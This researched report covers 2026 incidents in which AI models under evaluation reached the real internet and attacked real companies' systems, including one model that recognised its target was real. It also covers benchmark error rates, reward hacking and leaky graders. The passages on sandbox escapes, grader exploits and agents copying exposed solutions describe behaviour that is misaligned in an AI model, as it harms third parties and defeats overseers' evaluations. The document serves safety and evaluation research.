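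Irregular then alerted other developers. OpenAI (2026) learned of its incident on July 29 and disclosed it on August 4. Meta's incident became public within days. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* reports that Irregular called it the same environment fault that Anthropic had disclosed. By August 7, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) had linked all three developers' incidents to Irregular. Google's incidents had happened in May. Irregular says it notified all the developers concerned in late July, but Google did not publicly confirm its incidents until September, after a newspaper report, according to Sabin.

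The incidents were rare, which helps explain why nobody noticed them sooner. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had a 4 per cent chance of finding one. Irregular gives a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 for its advanced simulations, and says that the trouble usually began after hundreds of steps. It typically had two or three days to complete an evaluation. Because attacking was the task, its logs were also full of attacks, and most monitoring software flags legitimate moves in such exercises as well as illegitimate ones.

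Anthropic's own search was incomplete because the AI agent it relied on missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR's independent review. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from training, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic found no further incidents of similar severity.

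Testing the connection would have been much easier than reading transcripts. Anthropic says that measures such as checking every route to the internet could have prevented the incidents, and it now asks partners to verify isolation before each evaluation. It also asks them to confirm that every exercise has a solution, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for a workaround. Irregular plans to recheck fictional names before each run, since someone may register a matching domain after the first check.

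The open connection doesn't fully explain what the models did with it. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed that everything they reached was simulated. It has since withdrawn that claim, and now says the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It also says that one model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway.

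Anthropic suspects that flaws in its training environments contributed to these incidents. To test the idea, it trained a model on 80 real environments that agents had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than any of the released Anthropic models tested. The experiment makes the explanation plausible but does not show that it applies to these incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause in its training, and biased reasoning did not become more common during its reinforcement-learning runs.

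## What the measured error rates say about human vetting

Published error rates for human-built environments and benchmarks run from below 1 per cent to nearly 60 per cent. Ranking these rates, or averaging them to judge human vetting as a whole, would be misleading because each depends on which tasks the auditors examined, what they counted as an error and how good they were at finding errors.

### What each percentage is a percentage of

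These four rates come from audits of coding tasks.

| Rate | What the auditors counted | Out of | How they chose what to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.4% | Tasks with material flaws, mostly tests that reject correct work | 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified | Only tasks that o3 did not solve reliably |
| About 30% | Broken tasks of any kind | All 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro | Only the 286 tasks that a filter had flagged |
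| 23% | Tasks on which an attacker's wrong patch passed | 100 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 | A sample spread across the projects |
| 6.9% | Passing patches that were wrong | 873 patches in SWE-smith's training data | One patch per task in 12 projects, without exact copies of the reference |

SWE-Bench Pro had a higher measured rate of flawed tasks than Verified when both rates use the same denominator. The top two rows seem to show the opposite because the Verified rate covers only suspicious tasks, while the SWE-Bench Pro rate covers the whole benchmark. Across the whole benchmark, at least 16.4 per cent of Verified was flawed, compared with 27 to 34 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro. Among suspicious tasks, the rate for Verified was 59.4 per cent, while OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro classed 200 and 249 of the 286 flagged tasks as broken (70 and 87 per cent). These comparisons are rough because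 an agent's failures identified the suspicious tasks in one benchmark and an automated filter identified them in the other.

The 6.9 per cent is a share of patches rather than tasks, so it does not belong in this ranking. A task can have very weak tests and still receive only correct fixes. On DeepSWE, Rajan got wrong patches past the tests on 8 per cent of the tasks, but only 0.9 per cent of the passing patches from ordinary leaderboard agents were wrong. The 6.9 per cent also covers only false passes. SWE-smith's tests could have rejected half of all correct fixes without changing the figure, since nobody trained on the rejected ones.

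A random sample removes the problem of how auditors choose tasks, but the result still depends on how well they detect errors. Leaving false alarms aside:

measured rate = true error rate × share of errors that the auditors detect

A low rate can therefore mean that the tasks are good or that the auditors missed most of the faults.

### FrontierMath: from 1 in 20 to 42 per cent

FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, shows how large the effect of detection can be. After auditing SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI called for benchmarks that experts write specifically to test models, and FrontierMath was already one. Epoch AI developed it with funding from OpenAI and help from more than 60 mathematicians. The problems were new and unpublished, and a program could check the answers, which were typically large numbers or complicated mathematical objects.

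Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem in *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, and checked that a solver could not guess the answer or reach it by a shortcut. The chance of a correct guess was supposed to be below 1 per cent. A second set of reviews, on a random subsample, found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this rate with those of other major benchmarks and promised more review and larger rewards for reporting errors.

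In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and began a full human review. A month later it released a second version, which addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. The changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the numbers:

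| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical", and neither it nor the changelog sorts them by kind. A program compares each submission with a stored answer, so an error can be in the problem's wording, the stored answer or the program. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an early example of faulty wording. The first public sample problem made no sense as stated, and the mathematician who wrote it agreed that one formula was nonsense. It has since been corrected.

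If the 2024 subsample was typical and 42 per cent of the problems had errors at the time, the second reviewers caught about one error in eight. The true share may be higher, because the benchmark grew after 2024 and the later review may have used a stricter standard, but the gap between the two error rates is still too large to dismiss. Like the first reviewers, the second probably missed errors because a reviewer has to solve a problem to confirm its answer. That can take a specialist hours or days, and few reviews allow that much time.

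Some of these errors may have looked like limits of the models. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, GPT-5 solved 29 per cent of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 in a single attempt and 46 per cent at least once in 32 attempts. Doubling the attempts from 16 to 32 added only 1.5 percentage points. One would expect such a small gain if the remaining problems were too hard, but also if some of them had wrong stored answers. After the correction, all models scored higher, while their ranking stayed similar.

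### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, another set of expert-written questions, drew on more than 1,000 subject specialists and offered $500,000 in prizes. Gabor reports in *Every Benchmark is Broken* that, after the exam's release, the research organisation FutureHouse concluded that "about 30% of chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong". That figure covers only two of the exam's subjects, so it is not an error rate for the whole exam, and "likely" leaves room for disputed cases.

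Researchers who later rechecked all 2,500 questions confirmed 668 as correct, revised 1,143 that they considered flawed but fixable, and left 689 as uncertain, which means they judged at least 46 per cent of the questions to be flawed. The average accuracy of the eight models they tested rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on the revised exam, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. More than a quarter of the exam remained uncertain, so even a careful second review may not settle whether an expert's answer is right.

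Selecting questions for difficulty can also raise a benchmark's error rate. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 100 of which have a wrong stored answer, and the benchmark's makers keep only those that current models fail. If the models solve 700 of the 900 sound questions and none of the faulty ones, 200 sound questions and 100 faulty ones remain. The error rate rises from a tenth to a third, even though the quality of review hasn't changed.

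### Comparing human-built and generated environments

High error rates in human work don't show that machines do any better. For that, auditors would have to apply one method to both kinds of environment. Rajan applied one procedure to SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, but each of these combines human and machine work:

| Part of the task | SWE-smith | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | People | People |
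| Bug or change | Language models and other programs | People |
| Task description | Language model | Language model |
| Tests | People, for their own projects | People, or generated where none existed |

In SWE-smith, people wrote the tests that accepted wrong fixes, although a machine had made the bugs. SWE-smith's reference solutions usually undo a small inserted bug, whereas R2E-Gym's are real changes that a programmer could have made in many valid ways. In R2E-Gym, 59 per cent of the tested patches differed from the reference only on inputs that the task description did not mention, compared with 41 per cent in SWE-smith. Rajan therefore had to separate errors from a different amount of harmless variation in each dataset, even though the procedure was the same.

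The attacks on command-line tasks came closer, because they covered both generated and human-written tasks, but the two papers that report them give very different figures for how many of the human-written ones are hackable. Terminal-Bench 2.0, the human-written set, is also small. If its 89 tasks are a sample of what such contributors write, the 14 that *Terminal Wrench* counted as hackable are compatible with a true rate from about 10 to 25 per cent. An auditor would need about 900 generated and 900 human-written tasks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 15 and 20 per cent. General Reasoning audited enough tasks for that, but the totals in *Avalon-M1* do not separate human from machine work.

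*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides a closer comparison, though only of tests. MBPP is a collection of short Python problems with about three human-written tests each. Its extension, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang had an untrained model attempt the problems and found that 15.3 per cent of the programs that passed the original tests failed the generated ones.

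The generated tests also had faults. During training, 2,821 programs passed the original tests but failed the generated ones, and Zhang's audit confirmed only 47.6 per cent of them as wrong. Most of the others failed because a generated test rejected correct code, used an input the task did not allow, required an unstated convention, or hit a resource limit. Zhang had first put the share at 68.8 per cent, but lowered it as a human adjudicator approved more exceptions.

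On these problems, there were too few human-written tests, and some of the generated tests were wrong. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human authorship, because the two sets differ so much in size. None of these studies cleanly compares human-built environments with generated ones, so their error rates don't show which kind is better checked.

### What people contribute and what it costs

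There is still a good case for human vetting. When people publish their tasks, others can find the flaws and get them repaired, as happened with the FrontierMath sample problem. Rajan sent DeepSWE's maintainers a proposed repair for each of the nine tasks he had found hackable. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench-Science had already fixed the one task he had beaten with his one-shot attacks. This helps only with public tasks, though, and Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's problems.

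People can also explain what a task is meant to test. Rajan repaired four of the five Terminal-Bench-Science graders that had accepted corrupted results. The fifth accepted a reconstructed map even after he multiplied its values by 1.34. A sound method can underestimate these values, so someone who knows the field has to decide how large an error to allow. Tightening the limit without that knowledge might reject honest work.

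Some recent graders withstand attack, including most of those in Terminal-Bench-Science. But human review takes a lot of time and still leaves flaws. Engineers spent 404 hours on SWE-Bench Pro V2, and Rajan still found hacks on 23 of 100 tasks. Even at half an hour each, reviewing the roughly 2.2 million tasks available to Avalon-M1 would take one person more than 500 working years. Tasks that share a grader need less work, but people could still examine only a small fraction of the tasks one by one.

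Automated checks cost far less than human vetting. Model fees were about $46 for Rajan's main check of SWE-smith's patches and $2.51 for auditing 400 of NVIDIA's rollouts. These checks still need human judgement, because the models that make them may share blind spots. Epoch AI divided the work on FrontierMath more sensibly, using AI to flag problems and people to review them.

### Whether weak tests harm training

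Zhang also tested whether weak tests make a trained model worse. He registered the main analysis in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable measure after seeing the results. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and had four steps:

1. Zhang chose 250 MBPP problems for training and set aside 128 others, plus 164 problems from another collection.
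2. He trained five copies of the model on the original tests and five on the generated ones, for 400 steps each. Everything else was the same.
3. For each problem, the model wrote eight programs, and training favoured those that scored better than the rest of their group.
4. He scored all the trained models on the 292 problems he had set aside, using generated tests.

The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward in training. On the new problems, they scored 0.20 points lower than the others, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. Zhang had decided beforehand to count a loss of less than 1.5 points as small. This result met that standard, as did the results for two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta.

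The training method helps explain why the harm was so small. If a group contains both correct and wrong programs that pass, they earn the same reward, so training does not favour the wrong ones. Training reinforces only wrong programs when every passing program in the group is wrong, which happened in about 12 per cent of the groups with at least one pass. The share of rewarded programs that failed the generated tests stayed at about 15 per cent throughout training, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. Zhang concludes that training on the weak tests left existing errors uncorrected but did not teach the model to exploit the tests. Runs of 800 steps on the two other models also showed no increase in these errors, although the test on Meta's model could easily have missed a moderate rise.

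The result is reassuring about small models, short problems and unintentional mistakes. The scoring used tests of the same kind as the generated ones, which if anything favoured the models trained on generated tests, yet those models gained little. However, training improved all the Qwen models by only about 2 points on the new problems, so a standard of 1.5 points was quite lenient. The experiment cannot exclude a loss of 0.74 points, about a third of that improvement. On the new problems where the original tests were weakest, the models trained on original tests did 1.6 points worse, but Zhang ran that analysis after seeing the data, and the DeepSeek model showed the opposite.

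These problems also gave the agent few chances to use the exploits that did the most damage elsewhere. It had no repository history to search and no sandbox to alter, and Zhang found no signs of deliberate hacking. The experiment therefore doesn't test for the wider misalignment that Anthropic's researchers saw in models that had learned to hack.

Zhang cites other experiments in which the pattern of grading errors mattered more than their number. Random errors on up to 15 per cent of attempts did little harm to models' performance. In arithmetic tasks, however, false passes that followed a consistent pattern could make training stall or collapse. Flaws in real environments are usually consistent, because a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time.

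*Maco-RL* reports a case of harm in a larger training run. A language model that graded tool-using agents was too lenient about invalid tool calls, which contributed to repeated collapses in reward on one set of tasks. The developers tightened the checks, shortened the attempts and gave zero reward for malformed calls, and training was then stable for 100 steps. Because they made these changes together, the stricter grading may not account for all of the improvement. In an early run on another set of tasks, agents copied exposed solutions in 12 per cent of all attempts but in 43 per cent of the rewarded ones. A model trained on those rewards would have had a much stronger incentive to learn the exploit than Zhang's models had to learn their mistakes, because copying was an easier way to pass than writing the code.
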